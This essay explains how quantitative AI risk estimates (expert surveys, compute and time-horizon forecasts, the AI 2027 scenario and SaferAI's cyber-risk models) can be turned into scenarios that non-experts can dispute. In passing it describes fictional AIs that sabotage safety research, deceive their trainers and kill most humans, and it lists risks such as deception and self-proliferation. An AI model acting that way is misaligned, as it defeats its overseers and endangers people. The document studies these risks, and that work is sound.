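# Turning quantitative AI risk estimates into scenarios that non-experts can challenge

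## AI risk estimates, scenarios and what it means to contest them

Quantitative estimates of AI risk are numbers for how likely artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm, how large the harm would be, or how soon systems capable of causing it will exist. Most are based on specialists' judgement or on extrapolations of computing power and measured ability. Few outsiders can argue with the numbers directly, so researchers, companies and campaigners often turn them into scenarios, which are accounts of how the future might unfold. Forecasters, risk analysts, scenario planners and advocates of public deliberation disagree about how to do this, and about whether readers can dispute an estimate by disputing the scenario based on it.

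For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of the 24, the experts' average estimate was a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030, assuming that companies and governments take no further AI-specific precautions. The highest average, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development and self-proliferation.

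A reader who finds 21.5% far too high has no calculation to check. Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and could revise the answer over three rounds after seeing the other experts' ratings and reasons. Saeri and colleagues then averaged the results. They acknowledge that two experts who both wrote 20% may have had quite different disasters in mind. The catastrophes in question have not happened, so there is no track record to consult either. The data are public, but the reader can only set her own guess against the average guess of a panel of specialists (between 34 and 163 of them, depending on the risk), and nobody has much reason to prefer hers.

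But anyone can challenge parts of the claim, such as its definition of "catastrophic", which includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Treating those thresholds as equivalent would value a death at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues do not intend this and warn that harms at the same level may not be equivalent. Still, a reader who hears "catastrophe" may picture a million deaths, even though expensive cybercrime may account for much of the estimate.

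### Where the numbers come from

A risk model is a calculation that links causes to harms and gives a probability or an expected loss. For example, multiplying the number of cyberattacks attempted each year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the average damage per successful attack gives an expected yearly loss. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from experts and combining them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between those two values.

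A compute-based forecast extrapolates AI capabilities from computing power, research effort or measures tied to them. For example, if each tenfold increase in training computation has added ten points to a test score, a forecaster could make a crude projection of the date of a perfect score from the growth rate of computation. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, an AI with an eight-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

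Analysts combine these tools. For instance, they may use elicitation to estimate the steps of a risk model for which no data exist. The evidence available to the experts varies widely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cybersecurity panels, which can draw on decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases, with panels on biological weapons, whose members must reason about attacks that have never occurred. The survey by Saeri and colleagues uses elicitation without a risk model, so it gives critics little that is specific to challenge.

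### Three meanings of "scenario"

In risk analysis, a scenario is usually an event chain, the sequence of steps from a cause to a harm in a risk model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches one that begins when a company releases a model able to devise highly convincing phishing schemes. Criminals may then adapt the model for attacks, existing defences may miss the new method, and the attack may compromise critical infrastructure. Each of these three steps needs a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. With invented values of 50%, 20% and 10%, the probability that the release leads to compromised infrastructure through this chain is 1% (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01).

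A narrative forecast is a single detailed scenario that its authors offer as their best guess. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent example, a story with dated events and two alternative endings.

Exploratory scenarios are a small set of contrasting futures that planners use to test their plans and do not rank by likelihood. A labour ministry might ask whether its retraining scheme would work both if AI progress stalls and if capable models are free for anyone to download, without having to believe that either will happen.

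Confusing narrative forecasts, exploratory scenarios and event chains leads to objections that don't apply. "It will not happen like that" is a fair objection to a narrative forecast. It is almost irrelevant to a set of exploratory scenarios, which are not predictions. It is relevant to an event chain only if the critic names the step whose probability is too high or too low.

### Probabilities, conditional claims and plausible stories

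Saeri and colleagues use "scenario" in yet another way, to mean a one-sentence condition. Their 21.5% estimate assumes "business as usual". Under "pragmatic mitigations", meaning that companies and governments make cost-effective efforts against AI risks, the same risk drops to 12%. Both figures are conditional, so neither is the overall probability of catastrophe. Calculating that also requires the probability of each condition. If the two conditions were equally likely and the only possibilities, the overall probability would be about 17%. Someone who expects vigorous regulation can therefore accept the 21.5% and still argue that its condition won't hold, but not if they have only seen a headline that omits the condition.

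A plausible story claims only that its events are consistent with each other and could happen. A critic can refute it only by finding a step that could not occur, or two steps that contradict each other. Showing that the story is improbable does not refute it, because nearly every detailed story about the future is improbable. Each added detail can only lower the chance that the story comes true exactly as written. A reader who finds a story believable has also learned very little about how probable it is.

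Forecasts of when a technology will arrive raise a related difficulty. They are usually skewed, since the technology cannot arrive before today but could arrive decades from now. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 held the following (invented) view about an advanced AI system.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
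| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 11% | 48% |
| 2030 | 9% | 57% |
| After 2030, or never | 43% | – |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027 (assuming that no later year exceeds 18%). The median is 2030, the first year by the end of which the chance that the system has arrived reaches one half. A forecaster with these beliefs can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 77% chance that the system comes later or not at all. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their scenario explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". If the modal year passes without the system arriving, the forecaster ought to revise the forecast a little, but this does not show that it was wrong. A critic would do better to ask for the median and the reasons behind it.

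### Five things a person can contest

Contesting an estimate means identifying a claim or assumption in it, giving a reason against it, and being able to change the result or get an answer. Posting an objection that no one has to read does not count, because it fails the last condition, which is the hardest to meet.

Some disputes are about facts. In their pilot, Saeri and colleagues set the financial threshold for "catastrophic" at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. A reader can follow the citation and ask how much of that loss AI caused. This takes more patience than mathematics, but the records may not contain the answer. Drawing on a workshop with 22 specialists, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically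 do not record AI's contribution to an attack.

Parameters, the numbers that go into a model, are the hardest part for an outsider to challenge directly. Arguing that the second step in the phishing chain should be 5% rather than 20% requires some knowledge of both network defence and AI, and workshop participants thought that people who know enough about both are rare. It is still unclear whether skilled generalist forecasters could stand in for them on such technical questions. But an untrained person with access to the model can ask how much a parameter affects the result. In the phishing chain, halving any one of the three numbers halves the answer. In a larger model, some numbers will hardly change the answer, so there is no point in disputing them.

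A structural assumption is a choice about a model's form, such as the shape of a curve or which causes it includes. Suppose each of the 18 risks had a chance of exactly 10%. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 were different names for one underlying event, it would still be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this joint probability and warn readers not to infer a high one, since the outcomes are probably correlated. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, and find this assumption rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Spotting such an assumption usually takes training, but a lay person can reason about it quite well once someone has put it into words, such as by asking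 whether the 18 risks are separate disasters or several views of the same few.

Outsiders can often see what an estimate leaves out more easily than the people who built it. The survey's harm scale omits injury to animals and to AI systems, and 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. The most common omission in risk models is whole routes to harm, so many results may be lower bounds, as Jackson and colleagues note. A hospital nurse may know of a failure that is missing from a model's chain of events, but a modeller is again needed to work out how much the omission changes the total.

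Risk estimates also depend on values, which decide which harms count and how much. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, calls an event "catastrophic" if it causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues use a threshold of a million deaths, and an earlier forecasting tournament that they cite used 800 million. Tournament estimates of AI catastrophe by 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%. Part of the gap between those estimates and the survey's may come from who answered, since domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. But the two thresholds also differ by a factor of 800, and no technical training qualifies anyone to say which is right. Touzet and colleagues want far more quantification in AI safety, but they treat the tolerable level of risk as a subjective question that calls for democratic deliberation.

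These disputes are connected, since a disagreement about values can directly change the numbers. Saeri and colleagues concede that small changes to their harm scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

### Why the question matters now

Estimates like these, which until recently were mostly used in arguments among specialists, are now entering regulation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts, that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Signatories that develop the most advanced models commit to writing "systemic risk scenarios" (in effect, event chains), building risk models on them, and estimating the probability and severity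 of harm. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far, and justify the estimate, stating its assumptions and uncertainties. *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, from the CADE Project, a civil-society project on digital policy, describes how a taskforce of signatories discussed combining such forecasts into a single industry view.

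The obligations are less strict than they sound. Developers may express a risk estimate as a range of percentages or as the word "moderate". Their modelling must be at least "state of the art", but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is. Under the Commission's Code, developers send full reports to the EU's AI Office. They publish only summaries, with sensitive material removed, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Developers may interview lay people and consult communities to gather information, but the measure gives the people consulted no right to a reply.

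Some of this reticence is reasonable, because a detailed event chain for a biological attack could help an attacker. Workshop participants therefore favoured tiered disclosure, with general findings for the public and details for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested that a model's structure is often more useful to share than its raw parameter values, and less sensitive. Sharing the structure would suit lay critics well, since they are least equipped to challenge the parameters.

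Pressure is also growing for the public to have its own say. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Its members would be chosen by lot, hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants such deliberation to be central to international AI governance, and in July 2026 it issued recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) interviewed Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, about the idea. Such an assembly would need material to work from, and someone would have to decide how to present the risk estimates to its members.

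There are four competing positions on that decision. Advocates of narrative forecasts would give people one concrete, dated story based on a forecast, because specific claims are easier to challenge than vague ones. Quantitative risk analysts would keep the probabilities visible, so that every story stays tied to a calculation and its uncertainty. Scenario planners prefer several contrasting futures without probabilities, because they think the numbers are too weak to rank them. Advocates of public participation would let citizens frame the questions and write the scenarios themselves, because the choice of question determines much of what anyone can dispute.

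## The case for one detailed story built on a forecast

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit research group that published *AI 2027* in April 2025, is the best-known advocate of telling a single dated story. The group complains that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague". A claim that AI will transform society before long can't be proved wrong, so people learn little by arguing about it. Kokotajlo and colleagues instead made many specific predictions, including that by mid-2025 the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the forecasters, later reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the actual figure was 74.5%. Even a reader who can't code can see that the prediction was wrong, and by how much.

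A concrete story is also useful before any results come in. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, argued in a podcast interview (AXRP's *50*, 2026) that it lets other people point to an event and explain why it would not happen, or build on it. He added that a story is more compelling to read to the end than an abstract argument and makes the danger feel more real, which is an advantage only if the story is roughly right.

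Writing a detailed story also tests the writers, because they have to decide what a particular government does, whereas an essay can just say that "governments will respond". Lifland told AXRP that the team spent a while on an ending in which a long slowdown gives researchers time to make AI safe, but gave up because they could not find realistic international politics that would support it. They took this as a sign that a long slowdown would be hard to achieve. This is weak evidence, since they may have failed to imagine a workable path, but they might never have run into the problem if they had been writing an essay.

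Lifland accepts that so much detail makes the story less likely to come true. The team wrote what they thought most likely on the largest questions, such as whether the AIs turn out to be misaligned (have goals that conflict with those of humans). On smaller questions, any specific choice would have been improbable. Lifland recalled, for example, giving the particular goals of the story's AIs a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

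He also pointed out that choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't fix this. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary. The best guess for any one month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three (1 − 0.97³⁶). A story built only from likely months would therefore be unrealistically quiet. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably still has too few strange events, even though each one is easy for critics to mock.

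### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain. In early 2027 its AIs are close to automating all coding, and China steals the leading model. By the end of that year, AIs that do AI research have produced superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Along the way, staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain keeps racing, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the other it pauses for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

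Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, then added a hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises. Lifland said a single ending might have made the team look more certain than they were. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team also promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios.

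Five research supplements accompany the story, covering computing power, timelines, the speed of the final "takeoff" to superintelligence, AI goals and security. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that they turn the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution". That fairly describes what readers get, but it could suggest that all the research came before the story. According to Lifland, the team did most of the computing forecast early and used it in the story, but finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Those two forecasts helped space the events, but they mainly explain the team's reasoning.

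While the team was writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the explosive phase of AI progress moved from 2027 to 2028, and the other authors expected it even later. The team kept the story in 2027, partly because Kokotajlo still thought that was the most likely year and partly because changing it would have been annoying, as Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means that about four in five of the futures he had in mind would be slower.

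### The model behind the dates

The team's forecasts start from effective compute, the computation used to train the leading AI multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. A company that trains with four times as much computation, using methods three times as efficient, raises its effective compute twelvefold.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report was the landmark forecast of this kind. Cotra estimated how much computation a human-level AI would need by comparison with living things. Her anchors included the computing capacity of a human brain and all the computation animal brains have performed over evolution. She took a weighted average of the anchors and worked out when effective compute would reach it. Her answer centred on the 2050s, which now looks much too late.

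In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander traces most of the error to one parameter. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the later estimate was about 200%. Together with some smaller errors, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected. A millionfold increase takes about eleven years at the slower rate and about six at the faster one. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this parameter, and the blogger Nostalgebraist questioned it, though almost as an aside. The strange-looking anchors that critics attacked hardly affected the answer.

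The team's current tool, the AI Futures Model, uses measurements of AI instead of the comparison with brains. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. To estimate the effective compute an automated coder requires, the team originally extended the trend in time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and guessed how long a horizon the coder would need.

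Both steps involve a good deal of judgement. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The shape of the trend matters even more. On an exponential curve, every doubling of the time horizon requires the same proportional increase in effective compute. On a superexponential curve, each doubling requires a smaller increase than the one before, so the horizon can become infinite after a finite amount of progress.

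Lifland favours the superexponential curve because he expects AIs to eventually beat the best humans at tasks of any length, and such a system would have no finite time horizon. He also thinks that an AI able to do a hundred-year task would need few new skills for a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one minute to five takes many. In the original model he gave the exponential and superexponential curves 45% each (with 10% for something slower), since he knew of little data that favoured his view. He now gives the superexponential curve about 90%. But accepting that the curve must bend upwards at some point is no reason to think it will do so by 2027. Lifland based the bend partly on his intuitions about how hard the jumps in task length would be, and partly on past data. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal, criticises the original timelines model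 at length.

The model then adds a feedback loop. AIs that write code let researchers run experiments faster. Later AIs also acquire "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better research raises effective compute, which makes the AIs better at research. But new ideas become harder to find, and computing power for experiments is limited. Progress speeds up by itself only if the AIs' research skill grows quickly enough to overcome both limits.

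The team's original model did not properly account for ideas getting harder to find. In December 2025 they rebuilt the model, correcting this and other problems, and the forecast date for full automation of coding moved roughly three to five years later. More of that shift came from changes to the modelling than from new evidence about AI.

### An easier number to argue about

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs and people disagree wildly about the curve. They added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simple version of the method tracks the amount above 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate.

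Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months for the uplift's excess over 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Growing that excess from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

The starting value is open to dispute. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff estimated about 4 in an internal survey. If Kokotajlo's other guesses stay the same, starting at 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting at 4 moves it to about September 2027. A programmer with no interest in forecasting could have a useful opinion on which value is more accurate.

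The AI Futures Project also added a method that extrapolates the leading company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement deserves less weight than agreement among three separate groups would, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured the answers they already held. Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

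METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers some outside support, finding that the team's conclusions hold up after considerable simplification. The two main uncertainties it identified are how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks and how to measure algorithmic progress, the same quantity that spoiled Cotra's forecast.

### Grading the story and revising the forecast

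In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's predictions for 2025 with events. For each numerical prediction, they measured the pace of real progress relative to the story, where 100% means that reality kept up. The overall pace was about 65%, so a year of progress in the story took about eighteen months in reality. A note added later raised the figure to about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including the arrival of AI agents that impress in demonstrations but struggle to find users.

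Some predictions were much further behind than others. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The speed-up of AI research was well behind, mainly because the authors now believed that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had thought at the time. Averaging individual predictions rather than categories gave a pace of 75% (or 84%, using the median), but they thought this a worse measure and used the lower category average as the headline figure.

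Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model that matched the story's speed. But the graph the team published contained an error, and compared with the curve on that graph, the pace was only 66%. Someone who trusted the graph would have concluded that AI was progressing much more slowly than predicted, while the modellers could say it was on time.

The forecasts soon changed again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates forward, mainly because time horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. By August, the forecasters had brought the dates forward further.

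| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The rows are not fully comparable. In August the team announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, and some of the authors had assumed it while the supplementary materials implied the opposite. The medians also don't show how unsure the authors were. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

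In the August update, the authors also graded the story's chapter for mid-2026, which did worse. They had expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects and put its resources into them, but as far as they could tell, this had not happened. They had also overestimated the security of the leading American company. They called the public salience of AI their biggest predictive error, although they suspected that the survey they had chosen measured it poorly.

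Then, in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 (if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). That put the AI-driven acceleration about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

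The finding is less at odds with the earlier grading than it sounds, because the 75% pace was an average over many measures, including test scores and company finances, whereas the November figure covers only how much AI speeds up AI research. It does reverse the February verdict on that one measure. It also favours the story, because the plot written in early 2025 came closer than the elaborate model of August 2026. But the authors had based the story on an expectation of faster automation that they later attributed partly to a modelling mistake, so they may have been nearly right for a bad reason.

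The November update reports that all its authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

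To reach these dates, the team used several simple extrapolations, most of which point to the second half of 2027 or mid-2028. They also ran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it relies on a model whose typical runs had just proved wrong, and the team had not worked out why.

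The estimate behind the update is also fairly uncertain. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), gives METR's central figure as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At the bottom of that range, the same arithmetic would put the speed-up from AI below 1.1.

Tadepalli, who wrote *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), at first endorsed METR's findings but then grew uneasy about how forecasters used them. He thinks a likely cause of the acceleration is growth in computing power for experiments, rather than for training. His larger objection concerns the step from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. People who expect that step to be slow usually say that AIs will lack data from other fields, and METR's report has no bearing on that.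 The objection seems right within its scope. The November evidence should change a reader's mind about how soon AI will automate AI research, but much less about what happens after that.

### A story as a recommendation

Lifland and colleagues also call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. For the agreement, they refer readers to their second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The scenario is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They take control of the supply of AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and raise a shared limit on AI capabilities.

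Plan A describes the kind of long slowdown that the team could not make believable in 2025. As Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, they managed it this time by making the United States wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country must behave as it plausibly would, including by trying to cheat. He argues that anyone who proposes another AI policy should be able to say where it leads and show that the result is at least as good as Plan A's.

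The objection that "America would never do that" carries less weight against a story of this kind, because the authors claim only that the plan is plausible enough to aim for. Readers can more usefully ask whether China would sign, or whether inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, as the team estimates. One reader, commenting on the launch announcement, objected that in the story the US government never simply takes over the AI companies, despite strong political motives to do so. Readers who know politics can notice an omission like that without knowing any machine learning.

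Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A* that most rival proposals are so abstract that their contradictions are hard to see, and calls for many competing scenarios, some predictions and some plans. If others wrote them, readers could compare stories instead of accepting or rejecting one. So far, though, the same small team has made the forecasts, graded them and recommended a policy that depends on them. A sceptic may suspect that the team was alarmed first and that this shaped its forecasts. In 2025, however, the team published a revision that made its own headline date look too early, which is some evidence against this.

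### What a lay reader can do with the record

The size of the revisions is the most useful part of this record for a non-expert. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved about two years earlier between the start of 2026 and August, after the rebuilt model had pushed it back by even more. A reader can see without following the equations that any one date from this team may move by several years in either direction within the next year. She can also check many of the grades herself, since test scores, company revenues and Chinese industrial policy are largely public.

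The story's good grades so far are only weak evidence for the chapters that frighten people. The graded part of the story ends in mid-2026, before its AIs turn against their makers. A forecaster could predict OpenAI's revenue exactly and still be wrong about whether advanced AIs will deceive the people who train them.

The team is unusually open to challenge. It asks for corrections, and anyone can replace the parameter values on the model's website and see the dates change. But the published forecast changes only if a reader persuades the team. She has little evidence for judging METR's 80%, the number that did most to change the forecast in November. It was a guess, and METR's public report leaves out the specific evidence for ruling out faster growth in training computation as the cause.

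## The case for keeping the probabilities in view

Quantitative risk analysts want forecasters and AI companies to show the working behind numbers such as METR's 80%. They ask for a probability at every step between an AI system and the harm, with a range and a written reason for each. A story can help people picture the steps, but these analysts think it should be presented with the calculation.

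People who want to keep the probabilities in view object mainly to vague language. Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks describing the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examined how these frameworks covered cyberattacks. At the time, Microsoft's threshold was a model that gave attackers "meaningful uplift", Amazon's was "material uplift" and Google's was "sufficient uplift". Uplift is the help a model gives attackers beyond what they already have. None of the companies clearly defined its adjective, so if a model doubled the number of successful break-ins, its developer could argue either that it had crossed the threshold or that it hadn't.

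A few companies had used numerical thresholds. Magic, a start-up, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. An early OpenAI framework proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity, but OpenAI later dropped the figure for unknown reasons.

Vague predictions are also almost impossible to refute. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks. If recorded losses then barely change, the modellers have strong evidence of a mistake and can look for it. If they had predicted a "significant" rise, they could have claimed that almost any year's losses matched their prediction.

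Numbers can also be compared with a limit. US aviation guidance requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. But a numerical estimate is easier to refute than a verbal one only if someone measures the outcome. Insurers and police count cyber losses every year, so forecasts of those losses can be checked, but an estimated 2% chance of an engineered pandemic could go untested for decades.

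### How SaferAI builds a risk model

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published its method in December 2025. It has six steps.

1. Choose the event chains to model, by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, SaferAI's categories give 560 combinations, so the team keeps a small set that past incidents make plausible or that AI seems likely to change.
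2. Split each chain into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The chance of success usually needs splitting again, into steps such as entering a network and running malicious code.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, using incident reports and historical rates.
4. Pick a measure of AI ability for each factor, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that ranks its tasks by difficulty.
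5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could do tasks up to a certain difficulty and nothing harder. The experts repeat this for about five levels of difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of yearly harm.

The fifth step is the most useful because it lets an analyst estimate the risk from a new AI's test score without consulting the experts again. It is also the most questionable, because the link between a test score and real crime is still the experts' guess.

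SaferAI collects these guesses with a protocol called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answers alone and writes down their reasons. The group then discusses the answers, particularly where they differ most. Everyone then answers again, but nobody has to agree or change their mind.

For each answer, the expert gives a best guess, a lower and an upper bound, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the bounds. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. The stated confidence also shows how much an expert is claiming, since a range of 3% to 10% is a much stronger claim at 90% confidence than at 60%.

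The team then turns each expert's answers into a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely each value is. A computer runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times. On each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and works out the yearly loss. The team can use the resulting spread of losses to make claims such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage".

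The probability curves matter because a best guess alone can mislead. For quantities such as the number of attempts, SaferAI uses a curve with a mean of (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the smallest possible value, m the most likely and b the largest. In an invented example where a is 4, m is 7 and b is 16, the mean is 8. An analyst who used only the best guess of 7 would underestimate the average, because the number of attempts could be much higher than 7 but not much lower.

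One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the crime in question, so SaferAI also tried having a language model play five security specialists. The language model's estimates closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts, which is encouraging only if that group was right. Jackson and colleagues warn that this may be circular, because the system making the estimates is the same kind as the one being assessed.

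### A worked example

In this invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. That makes 500 attempts, 20 successes and an expected loss of $40 million a year. Now suppose that with AI there are 120 groups, each makes eight attempts a year, and 6% succeed. That makes 960 attempts, about 58 successes and an expected loss of about $115 million a year.

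| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Yearly loss if only this factor changes | A question a lay reader could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 120 | $48 million | Are the extra 20 new criminals, or old ones who have switched from other crimes? |
| Attempts per group | 5 | 8 | $64 million | Does anything else hold the groups back, such as the time it takes to negotiate a ransom? |
| Chance of success | 4% | 6% | $60 million | Does this assume that the victims have no AI of their own? |
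| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million | $40 million | Why would AI leave this unchanged, and whose losses does it include? |

The loss grows by a factor of about 2.9, which is 1.2 × 1.6 × 1.5. The number of attempts contributes the most (1.6), followed by the chance of success (1.5). Someone who had only read that AI makes hackers more skilled would probably have expected the chance of success to contribute more. If each change happened alone, the three increases would total $52 million. The other $23 million comes from their combination, because more groups are making more attempts, each of which is more likely to work.

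Suppose a regulator has set a limit of $100 million, and the estimate is over it. If a reader persuades the modellers that better defences would keep the success rate down to 5%, the estimated loss falls to $96 million, which is under the limit. Risk analysts want this kind of argument because it is about something specific and the result depends on it. It also shows how unreliable the result can be, since here it depends on a difference of one percentage point in the success rate, which nobody has measured.

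The last row of the table involves a value judgment. If the attacks hit hospitals, $2 million might cover the ransom and the repairs but not the cancelled operations. Including those could double the damage estimate, which would double every total in the example.

An average can also hide how losses are spread over time. A loss of $40 million a year could mean 20 ordinary thefts every year or one $4 billion disaster every century. SaferAI concedes that its method captures experts' uncertainty about averages, not the full spread of actual losses, so it probably underestimates the total when a few huge attacks cause most of the damage. SaferAI recommends modelling such attacks separately.

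### Testing whether a reviewer notices false numbers

SaferAI ran a small experiment on its own review process. The team gave a cybersecurity expert one attack scenario with twelve probabilities, each with a range and a written justification. They had falsified three of the probabilities and rewritten the justifications to match. They warned him only that some values might be false, and he objected to all three falsified ones.

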